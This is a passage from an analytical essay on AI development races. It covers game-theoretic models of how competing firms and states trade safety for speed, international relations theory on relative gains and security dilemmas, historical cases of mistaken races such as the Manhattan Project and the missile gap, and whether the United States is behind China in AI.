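In a second version, each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. Its safety is then

s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so weak teams are less careful than strong ones. A weak team can guess that it is probably behind, so this version gives some support to premise 3. But the most capable team still wins, because its extra safety doesn't use up its whole advantage. The low safety of weak teams therefore leads to disaster only when every team is weak.

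In the third version, every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to undercut it. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 causes a disaster 80 percent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 does so 50 percent of the time.

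The next table uses the formulas for the three versions to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader with a big enough lead can see that it is safe to be careful. The paper makes this qualification later on.

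The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. If μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### The danger of a close second

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a leader with a rival close behind. The second team chooses a lower level of safety than the leader, by exactly Δ, the gap in capability between them. Otherwise the leader could be more careful and still win. The second team never builds its AI, so its safety is never tested. If enmity is below 1, a second team that is further behind is also more careful, up to the point where the leader is completely safe.

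In the tournaments described earlier, by contrast, the racer who was behind had the most to gain from a gamble. The main difference is that luck could put a tournament racer ahead, while in this model the highest score always wins. A leader that knows the scores can lower its safety just enough to stay in front, so no gamble gives the second team a chance.

This result would hold even if a disaster hurt only the team that caused it and losing teams got nothing. The second team would overtake the leader whenever it could do so with any safety left, so the leader would choose a safety level of Δ and still win. But if luck also affected the scores, the second team would sometimes win, and its AI would be less safe than the leader's. AI development surely involves some luck, so in a real race both teams could cut safety, the leader to stay ahead and the second team to catch up.

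Others have questioned how far such simple models can be trusted. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from a model in which two players divide their resources between safety and capability, and argues that they end up in a safety race because of the model's unrealistic assumptions.

### What enmity can stand for

The enmity parameter combines a missed prize with harm from a rival's win, and it can represent either spite or a reasoned belief about the rival. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 might hate to see each other succeed, or each might have studied the other's plans and reasonably concluded that it would use a powerful AI to do harm. The formulas give the same level of safety in both cases.

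Observing how careful the teams were could therefore, at best, let someone estimate enmity, e, but not its cause. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust as one way to reduce enmity, which seems more likely to work when the cause is a mistaken belief than when it is a large prize.

Enmity (e) lowers the value of a rival's safe success, so it covers the worry that a rival will build a safe AI and misuse it. It doesn't cover another common worry, that a rival will be careless and cause a disaster.

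### Does a shared catastrophe stop the race?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms may keep racing even when a disaster would be very bad for all of them. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

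Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that stays out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This argument depends on the assumption that a firm can't escape the danger by dropping out, because its rivals will continue without it. Firms care about their position because there is a large prize for being first, even if they don't value rank for its own sake.

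As in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors make this race more dangerous because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Polborn finds the opposite in his earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown limit. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A race with many companies therefore may not be more dangerous than a race with two.

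David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows in simple algebra how a shared catastrophe can fail to deter anyone. Two players, which could be companies or states, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. If second place is worth nothing, their payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: −(1 − π)D

where π is the probability that the AI is safe, V is the value of a safe AI to whoever deploys it first, D is what a catastrophe costs each player, and I is the cost of deployment.

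Suppose π is 50 percent, V is 60, D is 100 and I is 10. Deploying first is then worth 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and coming second is worth −50. A player who has to choose between these two losses will deploy.

The expected loss from the catastrophe is 50 in both cases, so it makes no difference to the choice. The player prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, which is 20 here, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so.

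If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises from 120 to 1,020 and the lower limit stays at 20, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In this version of the model, players deploy at the same point as before, but more of those deployments have a negative expected value. The wider region doesn't mean that players become more eager to deploy when the danger grows.

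Tan's result assumes that someone will deploy, because the calculation compares going first with going second. A player who thought its rival would also hold back would compare −30 with zero, and would wait. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack may avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold fire. He defends his assumption for AGI by saying that the race is already under way and that players should expect their rivals to keep accelerating.

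The loss from a catastrophe also cancels out only if both players' AIs would be equally safe. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Its expected loss from coming second is now 60, so it would rather deploy first even if V were close to zero. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a company with this belief does become more eager to deploy first as the catastrophe gets worse.

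The premium can also be negative. If the company thinks its rival's AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, it won't deploy unless V is above 40, and that limit rises to 220 if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000. A larger catastrophe can therefore speed up a race or slow it down, depending on which company each one thinks is safer. If each company believes it is the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

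Players in this model care about their position because of the prize and because a careless rival could do harm. They do not value rank for its own sake. They are also risk-neutral, so the model includes neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building a dangerous AI whatever the other does. Each side would then have a reason to break a promise to stop unless the promise was enforced.

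*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the race is more likely to be a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt rabbits.

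The essay has a simple model of two sides that can build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then either controls its AI and takes something from the loser, or loses control, which is a disaster for both. For example, suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a disaster is worth −90. These are one side's expected payoffs:

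| Chance that the winner loses control | Build while rival pauses | Pause while rival pauses | Build while rival builds | Pause while rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 |

At 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever the rival does, but both sides end up worse off than if they had both paused. At 20 percent, it is a stag hunt, in which building is better only if the rival builds too.

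The switch happens when the chance of losing control is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad a disaster would be. In this example, that chance is 10 percent. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the switch would happen at 1 percent.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the switch happens at 50 percent only if winning is as good as a disaster is bad, which is partly a question of values. A commenter objects that some people might see winning as that good, for example if they think it would spread their values across the universe or that AI could save them from dying of old age.

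The switching point doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model. But that fear does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. If losing the race is worth −10 and the chance of losing control is 20 percent, a side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 56 percent. If losing the race were worth −30, that limit would fall to 38 percent. If losing the race were still worth −10 but the chance of losing control were only 12 percent, the limit would be 19 percent.

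This makes the essay's conclusion less reassuring than it sounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because each side would fear that the other might suddenly race ahead. In a stag hunt, that fear can prevent cooperation, as greed does in a prisoner's dilemma. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

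Tan's suicide region is also a stag hunt if we add an outcome, worth zero, in which neither player deploys. In the earlier example, deploying while the rival waits is worth −30, worse than both waiting. If both try to deploy, and each is equally likely to be first, each gets −40 on average, better than waiting while the rival deploys. Players in this region therefore race only if they are sufficiently worried that the other will. If V were 150 instead of 60, a player would gain 15 by deploying alone, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

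Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of being first. He replies that the result applies to players who haven't yet started racing. So the two sides mostly agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether a player in today's race could reasonably expect its rival to stop.

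### Releasing first, or letting a rival go first

The same question arises over when to release a product, where a company can have a good reason to let its rival go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI now or spend a period testing it. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

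Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 in each of two periods if its product is safe, and loses 450 if it is unsafe. The two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 22 percent. Testing always detects an unsafe product. A firm that has no rival and releases its product now has an expected value of −21 in the first period. This table shows a firm's expected value over both periods, depending on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

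| First mover's later share | Release, rival releases | Wait, rival releases | Release, rival waits | Wait, rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.5 | 31.2 | 25.8 | 39 |
| 70% | 28.5 | 23.4 | 33.6 | 39 |
| 80% | 28.5 | 15.6 | 41.4 | 39 |

At 60 percent, both firms wait. At 70 percent, each firm wants to do what the other does, so both waiting and both releasing early are equilibria. At 80 percent, both release early and earn less than if they had both waited, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

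Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in this middle case to fear of missing out, but the firms in their model care only about money. A rival's release makes early release more attractive because the two firms then share the market and, with it, the expected loss of 21. The benefit of not being second is 15.6 whether the rival releases or waits. If each firm had to bear the full loss even when both released, a rival's release would no longer change a firm's decision. This version of fear of missing out therefore depends on how the model divides liability.

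Firms may also delay in order to learn from each other. Suppose the first mover's share is 60 percent and testing finds only half of unsafe products. If neither firm releases, each has an expected payoff of only about 1.9, because an unsafe product may well pass the test. If one releases, the other can watch what happens and learn whether its own product is safe before releasing it. The expected payoff is 31.2 for the firm that waits and 25.8 for the one that goes first. In equilibrium, one firm releases and the other prefers to stay behind.

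The race to release depends on a large and lasting first-mover advantage, and the delay depends on rivals having similar products. Similarity can also make the race worse, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too. The firms are then more likely to end up competing, which makes an early lead more valuable.

The catastrophe isn't shared in this model. Each firm considers only what it will have to pay, not any further damage to the public.

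### Racing, pacing or either

Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed of development at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full speed. By contrast, the release model has only two periods, and the other models so far involve a single decision or a final choice about whether to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

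As in the first section's profit formula, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and falls at a rate β as its rival's increases. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep their capability exactly level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger.

In the simplest case, disaster occurs at a constant rate h whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β), is larger than h, racing together is better than pacing together, and no Markov equilibrium (one in which firms respond only to the current state of the race) can keep both firms pacing. If h is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

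With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs for the disaster rate are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.3, the firms race. At 0.7, they may race or pace, though both would be better off pacing. At 1.2, only pacing can last.

The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart. In the middle range between them, firms may race just because they expect each other to. This range exists because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, even if the firm doesn't care about rank. If a rival's progress did the firm no harm, β would be zero and the range would disappear, so the danger alone would determine what the firms did.

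In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up. This is harmless because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader therefore decides whether the race becomes dangerous, based on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts level with safety research and the follower is slightly behind. If the follower will slow down once it catches up, the leader does better to keep to the safe pace and let the follower catch up. If the follower will never slow down, keeping to the safe pace until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of less than 2 percent.

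The leader again takes risks because of a rival behind it, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public. Neither model gives much support to premise 3 as an explanation of the danger. The laggard's choices matter mainly because they affect what the leader does.

More danger makes restraint easier in this model, unlike in Tan's, because firms can see each other slow down and can speed up again if a rival cheats. Faster safety research and more patience also make pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger rises steadily as development gets further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

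Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can then abandon the safe pace and build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.7, their formula implies that pacing can last only if the delay is below about 0.2 units of time. In that time, a firm at full speed could increase its profit by nearly half if its rival stood still. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.6, and at 1 or above, pacing can last however long the delay is.

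Secrecy therefore makes this race more dangerous, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues complete ignorance is safest. The results differ because teams in that model choose their safety level only once. A team that learns a rival is close may cut safety, but it has no later chance to reward a rival for being careful. Firms in this race keep adjusting their speed, so they can slow down together and watch for cheating, but only if each knows how far the other has got.

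## States: relative gains, security and mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

Governments often know very little about how far a rival has progressed, and they have sometimes been badly wrong. During the Second World War and again in the late 1950s, Americans who feared a totalitarian rival's lead helped start huge weapons programs, although in both cases the rival had decided not to race. States also have more to fear from falling behind than companies do, because they have no higher authority to protect them if a rival abuses its lead, whereas a company can go to court.

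### When a partner's gain is a threat

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that this lack of protection makes states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from a deal compared with their partner. The partner might later use its larger gain against them. He proposed that a state values a deal at

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought that k was always above zero, even between allies.

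*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) gives an example in which a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner would gain 60. If k, the weight the state puts on this gap, is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts. It refuses only if k is above about 0.71. Grieco's formula therefore allows some of the deals he claims states refuse, those from which their partners gain more. Lieshout also objects that the decision depends on what would happen without a deal. A state facing imminent destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

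In this formula, k can come entirely from fear of what the rival will do, rather than from envy. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the two states will later clash, and that the weaker one would then lose 1.6 for every unit of the gap between them. A state that would be the weaker one expects to lose 0.8 per unit, so it acts as if k were 0.8 and refuses the deal. If the chance of a clash falls to 25 percent, k falls to 0.4 and the deal is worth 11, even though the state's preferences have not changed. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) makes this point with a formal model in which states' concern about relative gains depends on the constraints they face.

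Concern for relative gains can also make a state accept more danger. Suppose a shortcut in developing AI would gain a state 10 and its rival nothing, but might cause a disaster in which each loses 100. With a k of zero, the state would accept a probability of disaster of up to 10 percent. With a k of 0.8, it would accept up to 18 percent, because gaining 10 on its rival is worth 18 to it. The disaster still counts as a loss of 100 because it leaves the gap between the two states unchanged.

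But the calculation is the same for a state that is ahead and one that is behind. Relative gains can therefore explain why states race, but they do not support premise 3, that being behind makes risky options more attractive. Supporting premise 3 would require something like a critical gap, beyond which the leader could disarm or coerce its rival. A state about to fall that far behind would have an unusually strong reason to gamble.

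Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states but matter much less among more than two. For example, suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. With only one rival, it ends up 35 behind in Lieshout's example. If there are also two states that gain nothing, the average gain of the other three falls to 20, so the state is 5 ahead.

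In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions had avoided the problem, and Snidal offered another proof that didn't need them. In *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), Liberman also expected relative gains to matter less in a world of several powers, partly because states can change allies. This offers little reassurance about AI, which Americans usually describe as a race between two countries. An average over all states would also mislead a government that seriously feared only one of them.

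### When defense looks like attack

A state can frighten its rivals even if it wants only to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the term security dilemma to mean that many of the ways a state protects itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany could each regard their own ships as protection and the other's as a threat. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Germans pointed out that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

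According to Jervis, the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back while its rival armed. A state that could survive this can wait to see what its rival does, but one that couldn't may have to act at the first sign of danger, even if it would prefer that nobody armed.

The American debate about the hydrogen bomb centered on how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough safety margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two groups could agree about how likely the country was to fall behind and still disagree about what to do.

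A government can also leave restraint out of its calculations. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and concludes that Britain should build. It leaves out the possibility that neither would, as does Tan's model of AGI, described in the previous section.

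It is uncertain how much a state would lose by coming second in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that some analysts expect advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make missile defense so good that nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If he is right, a nuclear power could probably survive coming second, and would have less reason to take risks to avoid it.

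States that fall behind also have options that companies lack, such as sabotaging a rival's data centers or even attacking them. According to the paper, a preventive war between the United States and China is unlikely for now, partly because both have nuclear weapons, but not impossible if one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Premise 4, that the risky option is less safety, may therefore be wrong about some states, because their most dangerous response to falling behind might be sabotage or war rather than building AI less carefully.

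### Status and second place

On 24 July 1914, shortly before the First World War, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told his colleagues that Russia would have to take second place among the powers if it failed to protect Serbia. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon interprets this mainly as concern about status, a state's standing in a hierarchy. Jack Levy disagrees in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019). He thinks Russian leaders feared that giving way would make them look weak and shift the balance of power against them. When Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he said little about status and a lot about the balance of power.

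The quotation may reflect a state's concern with rank for its own sake, but a minister who cared only about security could have said the same thing, because states that seem weak may attract more threats.

Renshon (2016) also looked for the effect of status in data on many states. *Status Deficits and War* argues that states start conflicts partly because conflict can raise their status, and that the states most likely to do so are those with less status than they think their power deserves. This deficit depends on the rank a state thinks it should have, so a state in second place that believes it should be first has a deficit, while a state in tenth place that considers its rank fair does not.

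Robert Trager, who contributed to the roundtable, argues that some of what looks like an effect of wounded pride in this evidence could be an effect of power. A state is defined as having a status deficit if its power is high compared with its status, so states with deficits will tend to be powerful.

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon 2015) avoids this problem with an experiment that changed the threat to status directly. The participants were political and military leaders in a Harvard program for senior executives, and a comparison group from the Boston area. Some faced a threat to their status. All then played a game about war and peace in which they could keep putting real money into a losing cause or stop.

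Participants whose status was threatened wasted more money on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was clear only among participants with little power, whether Renshon measured their actual authority or how powerful they felt. Powerful participants showed no significant decline in judgment, which gives some reason to think that heads of government resist this pressure better than most people. However, the game measured whether people persisted with a failing investment, which is related to gambling for a lead but not the same.

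A state in second place can also become discouraged and give up, as the laggard does in some models of patent races. Levy points out that Germany, which had been trying to rival the British navy, abandoned the naval race in 1911 and 1912 because it couldn't keep up, and moved the money back to its army.

### Leaders who think they are losing

Prospect theory offers another reason why states that are behind might take risks. Jervis, Levy, Rose McDermott and Jeffrey Taliaferro have applied it to foreign policy. The usual prediction is that leaders who believe their country is in decline will accept gambles they would refuse if they were satisfied with its position.

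McDermott used prospect theory to explain President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. She argued that because diplomacy had failed and Carter was losing support at home, he saw himself as facing losses and became willing to approve a dangerous military operation. The mission failed and eight American servicemen died. Taliaferro argued in 2004 that great powers intervene in distant regions mainly to avoid losing relative power or prestige, and that they continue failing interventions for the same reason.

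The main difficulty is identifying the leaders' reference point. If Carter compared the situation in April with the one before Iranians seized the embassy, he was already facing a loss, and the rescue was a chance to undo it. If he had got used to the crisis, the rescue offered a possible gain but risked making things worse, so loss aversion should have held him back. As with companies, we can't infer from the decision alone which comparison he was making.

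Cabinet papers written before anyone proposed the risky option might show what leaders regarded as normal. But ministers may disagree about what is normal, and a leader who already wants to act has a reason to describe the present as intolerable.

Leaders may also take risks for purely strategic reasons. If they are certain that war is coming, and expect a 40 percent chance of winning this year but only 20 percent in five years, they should fight now, even if losses and gains matter equally to them. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, one of the cases Taliaferro studied, fits both the psychological and the strategic explanation. Japan's leaders faced the loss of their empire in China, and the American oil embargo would weaken their military position every month.

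It is also hard to tell whether a leader has taken too much risk. In an experiment with money, someone is seeking risk if they choose a gamble over a guaranteed amount that is higher than the gamble's average payoff. But nobody knows how to measure hostages' lives, national prestige and a president's chance of reelection on one scale. A rescue mission with a poor chance of success might still have been the best option available.

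### The German bomb

Premise 2 of the argument requires only that leaders believe they are behind, whether or not they are. But if they are wrong, they may create a danger needlessly. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) examines two American programs that began with this kind of mistake, through the stories of Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg.

Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that year and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He had good reason to worry, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December and Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build a bomb, were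 refugees who understood the danger of a German bomb.

Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and at its peak the project cost about 0.4 percent of the country's annual output. By June 1942, Germany had decided against a similar program. Belfield gives three reasons. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

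The Allies didn't know this at the time. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. By the end of the year, some people at Los Alamos, where the project designed the weapon, had heard that the Germans had given up. One of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason.

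Rotblat later described why others stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

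Fear of falling behind is therefore a good explanation for why many scientists joined the project, but a poor one for why they finished it. Once a project is under way, it gains other goals and supporters, and it may continue even after its members learn that the rival has dropped out.

Belfield calls the original American belief that Germany was ahead a mistake, but this seems too harsh for the early years. Germany began its research in 1939, and the United States made little serious effort until late 1941, so the Americans may well have been behind at first. Their belief became badly out of date in 1942, but they had no reliable way to find out. Even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs was a strong reason to act.

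Belfield suggests the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since governments would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. This is plausible but speculative, because the Soviet Union and Britain would still have had reasons to build a bomb after the war.

The case gives only weak support to premise 4. American physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded it would not. The race made the weapon arrive sooner, which was itself dangerous, but there is less reason to think it made the scientists skip this check.

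### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. In October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither Report to President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. If the Soviets had enough ICBMs, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and then attack or threaten the United States without fear of retaliation.

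American estimates of the Soviet force fell dramatically over the next few years.

| Source | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| Air force and CIA, summer 1958 | Several hundred by 1960–61, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s |
| National Intelligence Estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Ellsberg's later account of the 1961 intelligence | 4 missiles, all at one site |

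The first and last rows come from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, which Belfield quotes. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the air force. Belfield dates the figure of four to June 1961, but the declassified estimates did not fall sharply until September. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, so it was ahead on either figure.

The Americans were right that the Soviets had tested a missile first and could have built many more than they did, but wrong to assume that they would. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and that he had therefore been wrong about its aims too.

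The fear seems to have been sincere. Ellsberg and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg describes people who felt they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president. Much of their evidence was secret, so few outsiders could check it.

The estimate's effect on what the United States built is hard to determine. Belfield argues that the missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by around five years. But Eisenhower had already made them a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and he doubted the larger estimates. The fear probably affected the number of missiles more than their invention. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. That year the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more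 about Soviet plans.

Most of those missiles entered service after September 1961, when officials knew there was no gap. As with the Manhattan Project, correcting the mistake didn't end the program. The air force wanted more missiles, and McNamara said the government had been preparing for what the Soviets might build later, not just for what they had.

The Soviet Union was the state that was really behind. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, an American official, made clear in a speech that his government knew this. The next year, Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. This was a fast and cheap way to narrow the real gap, and it led to a crisis that Kennedy later said had carried between a one-in-three and an even chance of war. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so being behind may not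 have been enough by itself to make him take the risk. But the episode supports premise 3 better than anything the Americans did in response to the gap they had imagined.

Belfield gives two further examples of mistaken races. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 of their new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons, although the Americans had ended their program. Partly because of this assumption, the Soviet Union secretly carried out the largest biological weapons program in history.

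These cases show that such mistakes can be very damaging, but not that they are common, because Belfield chose them for being mistakes. He also mentions that American officials made the opposite error when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, which it did in four years. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) therefore argues against both complacency and alarm. It recommends that governments gather as much intelligence as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions, and assess it soberly.

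### Is the United States behind China in AI?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, a figure that left out earlier research and the cost of buying chips. On 27 January, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. President Donald Trump described the release as a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik.

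The comparison may have been better than he intended, because R1, like Sputnik, was a real achievement but little evidence of who was ahead overall. Amodei wrote that month that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, but that the savings were much smaller than people were claiming. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

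Independent measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index of capability, reported in January 2026 that every model to lead its index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Such an average can hide larger or smaller gaps in particular skills, such as breaking into computer networks. It also covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones they haven't released. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of it are often wrong. Two governments looking at the same models could reasonably disagree about who is ahead.

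The six-week safety test in the running example would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, or about a third of a four-month lead. An American company that skipped the test could therefore not say that this one delay would have let China overtake the United States, though several delays in a row might. A company may also be much closer to its American rivals than to its Chinese ones. If so, six weeks probably seems too long because of the domestic race.

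The American government doesn't claim to be behind, either. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to. He also said whoever wins in AI wins. His administration's stated aim is global dominance in AI. A congressional commission on China had gone further in 2024 and recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The American fear is therefore mostly a fear of losing the lead, which premise 3 doesn't cover without an extra argument.

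China's official goals are less clearly about AGI. A 2017 national plan aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which is a goal about rank. But the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its target is more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which a country could reach without having the most capable model.

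Some scholars think the race is mainly an American belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American or American-linked actors have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and fear of China helps them argue against regulation. The paper adds that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it cared about relative gains and thought it was in a decisive race.

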